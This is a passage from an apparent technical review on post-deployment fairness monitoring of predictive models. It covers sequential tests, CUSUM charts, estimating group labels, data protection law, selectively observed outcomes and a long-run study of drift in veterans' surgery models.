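The alert is still weak evidence, because the average gap over the six months is 12.3 points, only about one standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) above 10. Any chart of noisy data will eventually raise false alarms, and its settings affect only how often. By a standard approximation, this chart would raise one about once a year if the true gap were exactly 10 points. Raising the alert level from 10 to 20 would reduce that to less than once every three years, but the average time to detect a true 20-point gap would rise from 1.6 months to 2.7.

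Those settings would not work for sensitivity. With six eligible people a month in the smaller group, one missed patient moves the group's sensitivity by 17 points. Even with no real gap, the chart would raise an alarm every seven or eight months. A team needs to work out its settings from its own numbers, by calculation or simulation, rather than copy them from another project.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tried these same settings in September 2026, with a limit of 0.1 on the gap in selection rates, a slack of 0.01 and an alert once the accumulated excess passed 0.1. The chart was the last stage of a larger study of a common correction, which sets a separate cut-off for each group after a model is trained. Narla applied the correction in eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, income, law school, consumer lending, farm lending,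 healthcare, education and a benchmark collection. Two used the same law school records, so there were seven independent sources of data. With up to three types of model in each, there were 21 combinations.

The correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations that started with a gap above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05. A team that responds to an alert by moving cut-offs could therefore make a small gap worse.

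To test the chart, Narla simulated a relapse in which each corrected model's gap moved 60% of the way back to its original size. The combinations fell into three sets:

- Nine raised an alert within two steps of launch, because the correction had never brought the gap below 0.1.
- Five started below 0.1 and raised an alert seven or eight steps into the relapse. All five used the law school data.
- Seven never raised an alert. In six of these the gap stayed below 0.1 throughout. In the other, a model of student performance, it peaked near 0.13 without building up enough excess before the simulation ended.

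The chart can be slow to detect a gap just above its limit. For the student model, a gap of 0.13 adds only 0.02 to the score at each step, so an alert would take about half a year with monthly checks.

The nine early alerts are useful because a before-and-after audit could have recorded some of those models as improved. In one model of US census data, for example, the gap fell from 0.290 to 0.193. But the simulation provides little evidence about detecting drift in practice. Narla chose the size of the relapse, had no data from a deployed system and gives no false alarm rate for the chart.

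Very small groups also distorted the results. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates, but the criminal justice test data contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one has a selection rate of either 0% or 100%. For one model, the correction seemed to widen the gap from 0.545 to 0.714, but when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 records, the correction narrowed it from 0.385 to 0.187. Leaving out small groups also lowered one census model's gap after correction from 0.373 to 0.078, below the 0.1 limit. At least one of the nine early alerts therefore came from a group too small to give a reliable selection rate.

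### Tests that stay valid however often the team looks

Chugg and colleagues' method lets a team check the results after each patient and stop at any time. They explain it as a series of bets by a skeptic who thinks the system is unfair. The skeptic starts with a wealth of 1 and can expect to make money only if there is a real gap.

For the selection rate, the team takes one patient from each group at a time. Let a be 1 if the tool selects the patient from the larger group and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for the patient from the smaller group. Before seeing the results, the skeptic chooses a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5. Then:

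new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (a − b)]

With a stake of 0.25, the skeptic's wealth rises from 1 to 1.25 if the tool selects only the patient from the larger group. If the tool treats both patients in the next pair alike, wealth stays at 1.25. If it then selects only the patient from the smaller group, wealth falls by a quarter, to 0.94. The method calculates each stake from the earlier pairs, and a negative stake is a bet that the gap favors the smaller group.

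The team declares a gap when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false alarm rate. If the two selection rates are equal, each bet leaves wealth unchanged on average, whatever the stake. By Ville's inequality, wealth that starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however often the team checks the data, so the team doesn't need to correct for repeated checks. A CUSUM chart, by contrast, limits how often false alarms occur but not the chance that one ever occurs.

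How long the team waits depends on the gap. With selection rates of 30% and 20%, the tool selects only the larger group's patient in 24% of pairs (0.3 × 0.8) and only the smaller group's patient in 14% (0.7 × 0.2). The best constant stake is then 0.26, and wealth reaches 20 after about 225 pairs on average. That takes just under four months, compared with three months for the single test. Sensitivities of 80% and 70% give the same 24% and 14%, but at six pairs a month, 225 pairs take more than three years. The real method would usually need longer because the stake has to be estimated as results come in. Averaging the results of larger-group patients who arrive between smaller-group patients can recover some of that time.

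The advantage comes when the gap is larger than the team expected. With sensitivities of 80% and 50%, about 32 pairs would be enough, and the team could stop after five or six months without having planned for that.

Chugg and colleagues prove that, for a true gap Δ, the average wait grows no faster than:

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α))

This limit shows how the wait scales but doesn't predict its length. With the constants from the proof, the limit for a 10-point gap is over 100,000 pairs. In the experiments, the test stayed within its guaranteed false alarm rate and was almost always faster than the permutation test at the same rate. It also stayed within that rate when an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 steps, while the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its intended rate. The experiments didn't include a CUSUM chart or any other sequential method, so they don't show whether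 a team should prefer this test to those methods.

Three extensions matter for a monitoring plan. If the plan tolerates a gap of ε, the skeptic splits the starting wealth between two games, one for each direction, and subtracts ε from the difference in every bet. The team declares a breach when the wealth in either game grows 40-fold. The amount of data needed now depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance, so showing that a 10-point gap exceeds 5 points takes at least four times as much data as showing that it exceeds zero. For J + 1 groups, the team plays J games and raises the threshold to J/α. If the team checks the outcomes of only some patients, it can weight the results to correct for this, provided it knows each patient's chance of being checked.

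The method can also detect a gap that opens after launch, but it is not guaranteed to catch one that later closes.

### Monitors that report a range

A team may want to know how large the gap is as well as whether one exists. Henzinger and colleagues built software monitors that update an estimate of the gap and its margin of error after every decision. They distinguish between pointwise and uniform margins. A pointwise 95% margin has at least a 95% chance of containing the true gap at any given moment, while a uniform one has at least that chance of containing it at every moment, including all future ones.

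The pointwise guarantee is enough for a team that checks once, on a date set in advance, but a team that monitors continuously and acts the first time the range excludes zero needs the uniform guarantee.

When the monitor can see every relevant step of the process, the pointwise margin after t pairs is:

√(σ² × log(2/δ) / (2t))

Here δ is the accepted chance of error, 5%, and σ is the width of the range of possible values, which is 2 for a gap because it can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. For the trial team's selection rates, the margin shrinks to 10 points either way after 738 pairs, or about a year. The uniform margin takes roughly 3,700 pairs, or five years, to shrink that far. Both margins shrink slowly because the formulas allow for more variation than the actual selection rates would produce.

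These guarantees from Henzinger and colleagues rely on the strong assumption that the system is a Markov chain, in which the chances of the next step depend only on the current state. Those chances may be unknown, but they must never change. The monitor can therefore measure a bias that was there all along, but the guarantees don't cover fairness drift. If a vendor's update created a gap in month 13, the running estimate would average it with a year of fair decisions.

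The method needs more assumptions when some of the data are hidden from the monitor, such as applicants' credit scores. The chain must have settled into its long-run pattern, and the team must know an upper limit on its mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the process. In a simulated bank-lending example, a cautious limit on the mixing time made the margins very wide. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 would take about four billion observations for a simple measure and about a trillion for the gap in approval rates. A team screening 400 patients a month would need hundreds of thousands of years to collect four billion. The margins were far narrower in a smaller example with a tighter limit, but a research team is unlikely to know the mixing time of its patient flow.

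Any monitor has to assume something about how the system can change. Cano and colleagues show this with a coin that lands tails every time up to some unknown toss and heads every time afterwards. Someone who has seen only tails can't know whether the switch is still to come, so without such an assumption no monitor can guarantee anything about the long run. Likewise, the trial team can't know what next month's update will do, however much past data it has.

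### The case for formal tests

Formal tests involve many assumptions and long waits, but Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that teams should use them rather than plot the gaps and rely on judgment. They describe current monitoring of clinical AI as manual, sporadic and reactive, so patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline. A formal test has known error rates, and another team can repeat it. They add that formal testing fits what regulators ask for.

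Dolin and colleagues propose two tests of performance, which correspond to the two limits a monitoring plan needs. The first compares the system with its own baseline and raises an alert if performance has dropped by more than a tolerance set in advance. The second compares current performance with a fixed minimum. They write both tests for a single measure such as accuracy, but a team can use the gap between groups instead.

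Testing whether a gap has grown requires more people than testing the gap itself, because it compares four rates instead of two. If the baseline includes as many people as the later period, the chance variation doubles, and so does the number of people needed. To detect a 10-point growth in the sensitivity gap, the trial team would need about 330 eligible people from the smaller group in each period. Collecting the baseline alone would take about four and a half years. A fixed limit on the gap itself is more realistic for a small team.

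Dolin and colleagues also consider three alternatives. A model that keeps learning from new data can adapt quickly, but it needs frequent outcome labels and leaves no stable version to audit. Bayesian change-point detection estimates the probability that something has changed, but it depends on prior assumptions that are rarely reliable in clinics. Conformal methods, which track whether new cases look like the old ones, assume that the order of patients doesn't matter, but it does because of seasons, sites and treatments. These criticisms are fair, but some also apply to their own proposal, because its tests assume independent patients within each period and its performance tests need outcome labels.

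They acknowledge many of these limits, listing the shortage of outcome labels, the search for affected subgroups and the detection of gradual decline as unsolved problems. They also leave out generative systems such as chatbots. Their strongest point, that a team judging by eye also makes errors but doesn't know how often, holds despite these limits.

However, the proposal is misleading in recommending the baseline test for demonstrating sustained performance. Under its decision rule, a team that finds no significant drop accepts the hypothesis that performance is still within tolerance. But a test designed to find a decline can't demonstrate that there wasn't one, especially with little data.

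### Why a quiet monitor may only mean too little data

After one quarter, the trial team has 18 eligible people from the smaller group. If the true sensitivities are 80% and 70%, a single test at the 5% significance level has only an 18% chance of detecting the gap. After a year, with 72 people, the chance is 48%.

Silence is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the team starts out thinking that a 10-point gap and no gap are equally likely. The test stays quiet 82% of the time if the gap exists and 95% of the time if it doesn't. After a quiet quarter, the probability of a gap is:

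0.82 / (0.82 + 0.95) = 0.46

It has fallen only from 50% to 46%. It would be about 35% after a quiet year and would take the full 27.5 months to reach 17%.

Perfect results can mislead too. If the tool selects all six eligible people from the smaller group in a month, the team might report a sensitivity of 100%. A tool with a true sensitivity of 70% would select all six in about 12% of months with six eligible people (0.7⁶).

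Corrections for repeated testing lower the chance of detecting a real gap at each check, so the absence of an alert is even weaker evidence that there is no gap. With the quarterly correction described earlier, the team's chance of detecting the 10-point gap in sensitivity in any one quarter drops from 18% to 8%. Even if the team followed the plan perfectly for a year, it would miss the gap about 72% of the time.

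A margin of error shows how large a gap could still exist, which "no significant difference" does not. If both groups' observed sensitivity is about 80% after a year, the 95% range for the gap runs from roughly 10 points in one group's favor to 10 points in the other's. A 30-point gap is then very unlikely, but the team can't rule out one of 8 points.

To claim that the gap is small, the team has to start by assuming that it is at least 10 points, then look for evidence against that assumption. The evidence is sufficient when the whole 95% range for the gap lies below 10 points. If both sensitivities are truly 80%, the team needs 148 eligible people from the smaller group to have an 80% chance of getting this result. That would take almost 25 months, about as long as finding a gap.

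The team can shorten the wait by accepting more false alarms, since monitoring doesn't require a 5% false-alarm rate. At 20%, it would need 97 eligible people instead of 165 to detect the 10-point gap, which would take 16 months instead of 27.5. This may be worthwhile if a nurse can check an alert by reading records for an afternoon, and a missed gap keeps eligible patients out of the trial.

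## Studies of missing data: unknown group membership and unknown outcomes

The calculations for the trial team assumed that it knew each patient's group and which rejected patients were eligible. Many teams know neither. They may lack group labels because nobody asked or the law restricts asking. They often lack outcome labels because staff check or treat only the people the system picks out.

### Ways to get group labels

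Asking people gives the most accurate labels, but only for those who answer. LinkedIn asks its US members about race and ethnicity in a voluntary survey and has answers from about 6% of them (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). People who answer may differ from people who don't. The LinkedIn researchers tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of bias right, but they struggled to estimate its size. A research team that enrolls participants in person can probably get answers from a much larger share if it asks at enrollment.

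Linking means copying labels from another record, such as a hospital register. It covers people who would ignore a survey, but it also copies any errors in the other record and uses information that people gave for a different purpose.

A trusted third party can hold the labels and return only totals. Airbnb uses an outside organization this way to measure gaps in how often bookings are accepted. LinkedIn does something similar with two of its own teams, one holding the race data and the other holding the system's scores and outcomes. Each team encrypts the member IDs with its own key, and the IDs still match after both keys have been applied. The first team adds up encrypted results for each group, and the second decrypts only the sums. Few research teams could build this, but a colleague outside the project can keep the labels, receive a file of study numbers and results, and send back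 a table of counts. The colleague should merge very small groups, because a count of one can identify a person.

The last option is to estimate the labels. The usual US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census data on surnames and neighborhoods:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / the sum of this product over all groups

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. Suppose also that 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans live in a certain neighborhood. The chance that a person with that surname who lives in that neighborhood is Black is 0.4 × 4 / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or 73%.

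The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, but relatives often share a surname and live near each other, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), an earlier LinkedIn paper, reports that the estimates also work less well for younger people, possibly because the census data are old.

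### How wrong labels change a gap

Suppose the trial team's tool screens 850 patients from the larger group and selects 30% of them, and screens 150 from the smaller group and selects 20%. The team estimates each patient's group and mislabels 50 patients from each, so 90% of the labels are correct. The table shows what the team would measure.

| | True labels | Errors unrelated to selection | Errors that follow neighborhood |
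|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, labeled as larger group | 255 of 850 (30.0%) | 250 of 850 (29.4%) | 262 of 850 (30.8%) |
| Selected, labeled as smaller group | 30 of 150 (20.0%) | 35 of 150 (23.3%) | 23 of 150 (15.3%) |
| Gap | 10.0 points | 6.1 points | 15.5 points |

In the middle column, the tool selects mislabeled people at the same rate as everyone else in their true group. A third of the people labeled as the smaller group really belong to the larger one and pull its rate up. In general:

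measured gap = true gap × (share of those labeled "smaller group" who belong to it − share of those labeled "larger group" who belong to the smaller one)

Here that is 10 × (100/150 − 50/850), or 6.1 points. A team with a limit of 8 points would see no breach.

In the last column, the errors depend on where people live. The 50 mislabeled members of the smaller group live in well-off areas, where patients have fuller medical records, and the tool selects 15 of them. The 50 mislabeled members of the larger group live in poorer areas, and the tool selects only 8 of them. Because the estimated labels partly reflect neighborhood, the gap looks 50% larger than it is.

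### Estimated labels against self-reported ones

Xin and colleagues found both effects in real records. They estimated race from first name, surname and address for 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race was on file. The estimates were right for 81% of voters. But of the 433,825 voters who had described themselves as Black, the method labeled only 65% as Black and 32% as White. The paper gives an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, but this is the share of voters labeled Black who had described themselves as Black.

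They then gave each voter the average car insurance premium for that person's ZIP code, age group and sex. Using self-reported race, they found that premiums averaged $2.66 a month more for Black voters than for White voters. Mixing the groups through mislabeling would have shrunk this gap to $1.71 on its own, but the gap measured with estimated labels was $3.42, or 29% too large. Estimated labels shrank the gap for Hispanic voters from $3.55 to $3.32, and the gap for Asian voters from $2.04 to $1.77. A team therefore can't assume that estimated labels understate a gap, and it can't correct every group by the same factor.

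The likely explanation is the neighborhood effect, in which the method tends to assign people the race that predominates in their area. The study may exaggerate this effect, because its premiums differed only by ZIP code, age and sex, and address is also an input to the race estimate. The error may be smaller for outcomes that depend less on where people live. The error remained after adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment. The adjusted gap for Black voters was $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with estimated race.

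BISG's accuracy is similar in Florida. *STRATA* (2025), citing Argyle and Barber, reports a 15.1% error rate on Florida voters and notes that BISG almost never assigns anyone to the "Other" category. The method is therefore unlikely to help much when a team is concerned about bias against a small ethnic group outside the main census categories.

Some of the error comes from assigning each person to a single category. Meta's advertising system assigns a race once its probability passes 50%. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that ignoring errors in such estimates may understate gaps. LinkedIn instead uses the probabilities as weights, so the person in the earlier example would count as 0.73 of a Black member and 0.27 of a White member.

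Weighting alone can still understate gaps. *ℓBISG* (2026) reports that a correction called BIRDiE removes this bias if the probabilities are accurate and if surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. The second condition could fail for the trial team if its tool handled interpreted consultations badly, because surnames within an ethnic group can indicate who immigrated recently. *ℓBISG* also describes how to estimate the probabilities from lists of names for each group instead of census tables of name frequencies. This method performed as well as the standard one on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, so it may help teams in countries without such tables.

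*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) proposes using the outcome to help estimate race, because it often carries information about race. All of these methods still need some self-reported labels. With a sample of them, a team can calculate the gap for the same people once with the labels and once with the estimates, and see how far off the estimated gap is.

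### The law in the EU and the UK

EU law treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as "special categories" of personal data, which organizations may process only on specific grounds. Age and sex are not on the list, so a team can monitor gaps by age and sex under the ordinary data protection rules.

The EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, which the July 2026 amendment added, provides a ground for using special categories to detect and correct bias. The provision it replaced covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI. The European Union gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias can keep some groups from getting a service. The provision already applies, although most of the high-risk rules do not. It comes with six conditions:

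- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- The team limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorized people have access, and the team documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The team deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
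- The team's records explain why it needed the data.

Two of these conditions make monitoring harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out using a third party, so a team should take legal advice before sending ethnicity data to an outside statistician. Using a colleague in the same organization seems safer. The deletion rule may prevent a team from recalculating its baseline later, so the team should keep the counts for each group, in cells large enough that they identify nobody.

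The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has taken a firm position against estimated labels. It audited makers of AI recruitment tools from August 2023 to May 2024. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), describes several providers that inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. The report concludes that such information is "not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively". It also treats inferred ethnicity as special category data, just like ethnicity that a candidate reports on a form. Providers had often inferred it without a lawful basis and without telling the candidates.

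The report gives no error rates for these inferences. The ICO doubts them because the providers generally could not show that their labels were reliable and had to use broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian". The providers could not estimate disability or religion at all. The North Carolina results support the ICO's doubts, but they don't show that estimated labels are useless for every purpose. The ICO instead suggests an optional survey after the recruitment process, used only to monitor bias. It considers equality records of new hires more accurate than inference, but warns that reusing them would probably break the rule against using data for a new purpose. Those records also leave out applicants who didn't get the job.

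The companies fully accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations, which covered all aspects of data protection, and partly accepted the rest. The practical advice for a UK team is to ask people which groups they belong to. In the US, however, Xin and colleagues explain that the law generally bars lenders from asking about race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators have relied on estimates.

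### The privacy objection

Someone could use ethnicity records collected for a fairness check to discriminate against the people in them. Osoba and colleagues warn that others could identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results or reuse the data for another purpose, and that users may lose trust. These harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect, and they grow as teams collect more data and keep it longer. The ICO found that one company had inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity and then let recruiters filter people in or out by those traits.

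The reply is that without labels the bias remains but nobody can measure it. Leaving ethnicity out of a model doesn't remove the bias either. The hospital admissions model described earlier found fewer true cases among Black and Hispanic patients even when race was not an input. European data protection bodies took a middle position in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, they wanted the law to continue to limit the use of sensitive data for detecting bias to strictly necessary, narrowly defined cases. The final law kept the "strictly necessary" test.

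So the practical problem is how little a team can hold, and for how short a time. LinkedIn never stores its estimates. It computes them when needed, encrypts them at once and deletes them after each run. It also adds noise to the survey answers, keeping each true answer with probability:

e^ε / (e^ε + 5)

LinkedIn would keep each answer with a probability set by ε, and otherwise switch it at random to one of the other five categories. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε at 2, about 60% of the answers would stay unchanged. No single record could then prove what somebody had said, but the totals could still be corrected for the known error rate.

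This works for millions of members but poorly for a small team. With the same setting, a group of 60 among the trial team's 400 monthly patients could be reported as anywhere from about 36 to 84. A locked file with a named keeper and a deletion date would suit that team better.

### Late outcomes and outcomes only for the selected

Even with perfect group labels, a team still needs outcome labels, which Dolin and colleagues describe as often late, costly or unavailable after launch.

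When outcomes take time to observe, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning sign. For example, if a model predicts survival at 30 days, the team can also track how well it predicts survival at 5 days. The earlier outcome can give a misleading picture of gaps between groups if one group's problems tend to appear later, so teams should use it to prompt a check and still measure survival at 30 days.

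A harder problem arises when staff check only the people the system selects, as the trial's research nurse does. Here are ten months of invented results, using the rates from the previous section.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 3,400 | 600 |
| Selected | 1,020 | 120 |
| Selected and eligible | 272 | 42 |
| Rejected but eligible (unknown to the team) | 68 | 18 |
| Share of selected who are eligible | 27% | 35% |
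| True sensitivity | 80% | 70% |

The only eligible patients the team knows about are those the tool selected, so the team calculates a sensitivity of 100% for both groups. If it instead calculates the share of selected patients who are eligible, the tool seems to work better for the smaller group. Neither calculation includes the 18 eligible patients the tool missed in that group.

The remedy is to check some of the rejected patients, chosen at random. Suppose the nurse reads a quarter of the larger group's 2,380 rejected records and half of the smaller group's 480. On average, the nurse will find 17 eligible patients in the first sample and 9 in the second. Multiplying by 4 and by 2 gives estimates of 68 and 18 missed patients, and the true sensitivities reappear:

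272 / (272 + 68) = 80%

42 / (42 + 18) = 70%

Any one sample will give a less exact estimate. The nurse would usually find 5 to 13 eligible patients in the smaller group's sample, which would put the estimated sensitivity between 81% and 62%. Reading all 480 of that group's rejected records would remove this source of error, but the nurse would have to read 48 records a month instead of 24. If the nurse's time is short, it is better to read fewer records from the larger group.

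The team must pick the rejected records for review at random. If a nurse picks the rejections that look doubtful, they will contain more missed patients per record, and scaling up from them will overestimate the total. The team can sample more heavily near the tool's cut-off, as long as every rejected patient has a known chance of being sampled and the team weights the results accordingly. Ideally, the nurse reads the records of selected and rejected patients mixed together, without knowing which are which.

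Reading records works here because the tool's decision doesn't change whether a patient is eligible. An employer can't find out from a file how a rejected applicant would have performed. It would have to hire some rejected applicants at random, which costs more than reading records. Similar random selection in medicine or lending may also expose people to harm. A team that can't select people at random can still monitor selection rates, but should not report sensitivity.

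### When a good intervention makes a model look bad

When a model correctly warns of a bad outcome and good care prevents it, the warning can be recorded as a false alarm (see the first section). *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* calls this problem particularly difficult.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how large the effect can be. They took a published hospital model and simulated clinicians treating more of the patients it flagged, which prevented some of the bad outcomes. As treatment became more frequent and effective, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model was unchanged. An AUC below 0.5 means that the ranking appears reversed, in this case because most of the remaining bad outcomes were among patients the model had rated low-risk. A team that relied on the AUC alone might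 withdraw a model whose score had fallen because it was helping clinicians prevent bad outcomes.

The effect can also hide a gap between groups. In the hospital example, the model flagged 240 of group A's 300 true cases and 120 of group B's 200. Suppose the nurses' calls now prevent half of the visits among group A's flagged patients but only a quarter among group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
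| Flagged, still visited | 120 | 90 |
| Not flagged, visited | 60 | 80 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 67% | 53% |
| Visits prevented | 120 | 30 |
| Corrected sensitivity | 80% | 60% |

The apparent gap in the monitoring data has narrowed from 20 points to 14, even though the model is as unequal as before and the calls also help group B less than they did.

Ansari and colleagues correct for this by adding back the prevented outcomes. Written in counts, their formula is:

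sensitivity = 1 − bad outcomes among unflagged patients / (all recorded bad outcomes + outcomes prevented)

For group A, that is 1 − 60/(180 + 120), or 80%. The number of visits prevented is the effect of the treatment multiplied by the number of people treated, minus the same product from before launch, which is zero in this example because nobody phoned patients then. Each call lowers the chance of a visit by 30 percentage points in group A and 15 in group B, so 400 calls in group A prevent 120 visits and 200 calls in group B prevent 30.

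The weak point is the estimate of the treatment effect. To estimate it from ordinary records, a team must account for everything that influences both who gets treated and how they fare, and the team can't test whether it has done so. Bias monitoring also requires a separate estimate for each group. If the hospital used the average effect of 25 points for everyone, the corrected sensitivities would be 79% and 64%, a gap of 15 points that is barely closer to the truth than the uncorrected gap.

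The method recovered the true figures in simulations with a million patients, but the paper includes no test of it on real treatment decisions. The method covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model influences staff only through its flags. It should be least sensitive to errors in the treatment effect where capacity is fixed. For example, if an intensive care unit is always full, a model changes which patients get beds but not how many do.

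A team can also withhold the output for a random share of patients and measure performance on them. This is the most direct method, but Ansari and colleagues object that it may put patients at risk once the tool has become part of normal care. Monitoring health outcomes alone doesn't identify the cause of a poor result, which may be a bad model, staff who ignore it or a treatment that doesn't work. A silent run before launch is a good source for the baseline because nobody acts on the predictions, so they can't affect outcomes.

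The share of unflagged patients who go on to have the bad outcome is still usable without correction, as long as the model affects care only through its flags. If it rose only in group B, that would be a real warning. But here it is 10% in both groups despite the 20-point gap in sensitivity, so the team can't rely on it alone.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Some outcome labels arrive on time for everyone but are still wrong for one group. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, call this label bias. Their example is a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care patients in Bern, Switzerland. The data didn't record circulatory failure directly, so the researchers used a stand-in that clinicians had approved, high blood lactate combined with low blood pressure. When they checked it, they realized that it could fail for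 neurological patients, who often receive drugs that keep their blood pressure up. They concluded that they should compare results by reason for admission as well as by age and sex. They could not compare results by ethnicity, because the hospital data didn't include it.

The same problem can arise wherever records measure use of a service rather than need for it, as happened with a US algorithm that used health spending to represent illness. In the hospital example, suppose that some group B patients go to a different emergency department, whose visits the hospital doesn't record. The model has little data on these patients, so it seldom flags them, and its true sensitivity in group B falls to 60% (120 of 200 visits), against 80% in group A. The hospital's records miss 10 of the 120 visits by flagged patients in group B and 50 of the 80 by unflagged ones. Recorded sensitivity in group B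 is therefore 110/140, or 79%, which hides nearly all of the 20-point gap.

More data of the same kind would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. Having a nurse check a random sample of unflagged patients wouldn't help either if the nurse used the same hospital's records. The team needs a second source, such as insurance claims or phone calls asking a random sample of patients in each group whether they went to any emergency department that month.

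## Long-run records: how bias changes after a model is built

Few records follow a gap for years in a live system. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature up to November 2023 and identifies 39 sources on how to monitor clinical AI. A third were simulations, and only nine reported testing or using a method in a clinic. Most long-run evidence therefore comes from replays, in which researchers build a model on old data and run it on records from later years.

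### Eleven years of veterans' surgery

*Emerging algorithmic bias*, by Sharon Davis and three colleagues, is a retrospective study of 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. Davis and colleagues trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They based the design on a risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons has offered for over ten years, and left race out of the inputs. They scored every operation from January 2014 to September 2023 and measured the gaps between Black and White patients, and between women and men, in each of the 39 quarters. They also ran a second version of each model, which they updated during that period.

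In 2013 all three models were already more accurate for women, by 9 to 13 percentage points. This was less of an advantage than it sounds, because accuracy is the share of all patients classified correctly, and when only about 2% get pneumonia, it depends almost entirely on those who stay well. The pneumonia model's sensitivity, the share of actual cases it identifies, was 18 points lower for women than for men, and the readmission model's was 14 points lower.

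Over the next ten years, the accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three original models. The updates affected each model differently.

| Model | Number of updates | Accuracy gap by sex, original model | Accuracy gap by sex, updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | Widened | Widened less |
| Readmission | 6 | Widened | Stayed near its starting size |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Widened | Widened about as much |

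The pneumonia model also became less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Its accuracy fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients. It had started out 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so the gap probably closed before it grew in the other direction, and a team that checked only in the early years might have reported progress. Updates raised accuracy for both groups but didn't close the gap.

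Other gaps were stable. The readmission model had the largest overall decline, but its racial gaps barely changed. Calibration gaps between Black and White patients showed no significant trend in any of the three models, with or without updates, although they rose in 2023 in the readmission and pneumonia models.

Changing outcome rates can't explain all of the drift. As the hospital example in the first section showed, a change in rates alone doesn't change sensitivity or the false positive rate. But specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate, drifted for both sexes in all three models. Something else must have changed too, perhaps the mix of patients or how hospitals recorded them.

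### How one gap can shrink while another grows

In the original pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men shrank over the same years that the accuracy gap grew. It shrank because calibration got worse for men while staying stable for women.

This could happen if, for example, the model starts to overestimate men's risk while its predictions for women stay as good as they were. The figures used here are invented. Calibration error here means the average distance between the predicted risk and the actual rate.

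| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, women | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| Calibration error, men | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Calibration gap | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
| Accuracy, women | 89% | 89% |
| Accuracy, men | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy gap | 9 points | 14 points |

The inflated predictions push more healthy men over the cut-off, which was a risk of only 3.7% in the real model. Those men become false positives, so the model's accuracy for men falls further behind its accuracy for women. The model has not improved for either group, but a team that monitored only the calibration gap would report that it had become fairer. Plotting each group's figures next to the gap avoids this mistake.

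### What the updates could and could not fix

The update procedure monitored only calibration across all patients together. As outcomes came in, a program compared them with the predicted risks, and a detector raised an alert when the error grew. A second procedure then chose the mildest change that would improve predictions for recent patients. It could leave the model unchanged, shift all the predicted risks up or down, rescale them along a straight line, or adjust them along a curve.

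None of these options rebuilds the model. Each gives the same correction to a woman and a man with the same predicted risk, so it can fix an error that both groups share but can't fully fix one that affects only men. Men also made up 91% of the cases, so the corrections mostly reflected their results. This probably explains much of the mixed record. For pneumonia, the updates improved calibration more for men than for women, and in later years the calibration gap was wider with updates than without them. A team that looked only at the gap would conclude that the updates did harm, even though they improved calibration.

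The trade-off was more worrying for the readmission model, because the updated version would have missed more of the patients who came back. Updating restored the model's overall accuracy and returned the accuracy gap by sex to about its starting size. But it also lowered sensitivity, which had been rising over the years in the original model, to below its 2013 level.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance level of 1%. They list nine measures for three models and two pairs of groups. With and without updates, that makes 108 trends, of which about one would be significant by chance. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be noise, but any single result could be. When outcomes are rare, accuracy and specificity are nearly equal, so a trend in both is one finding. At one point in the discussion,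 they credit updating with reducing the accuracy gap by sex in the pneumonia model, although their tests had found no effect there.

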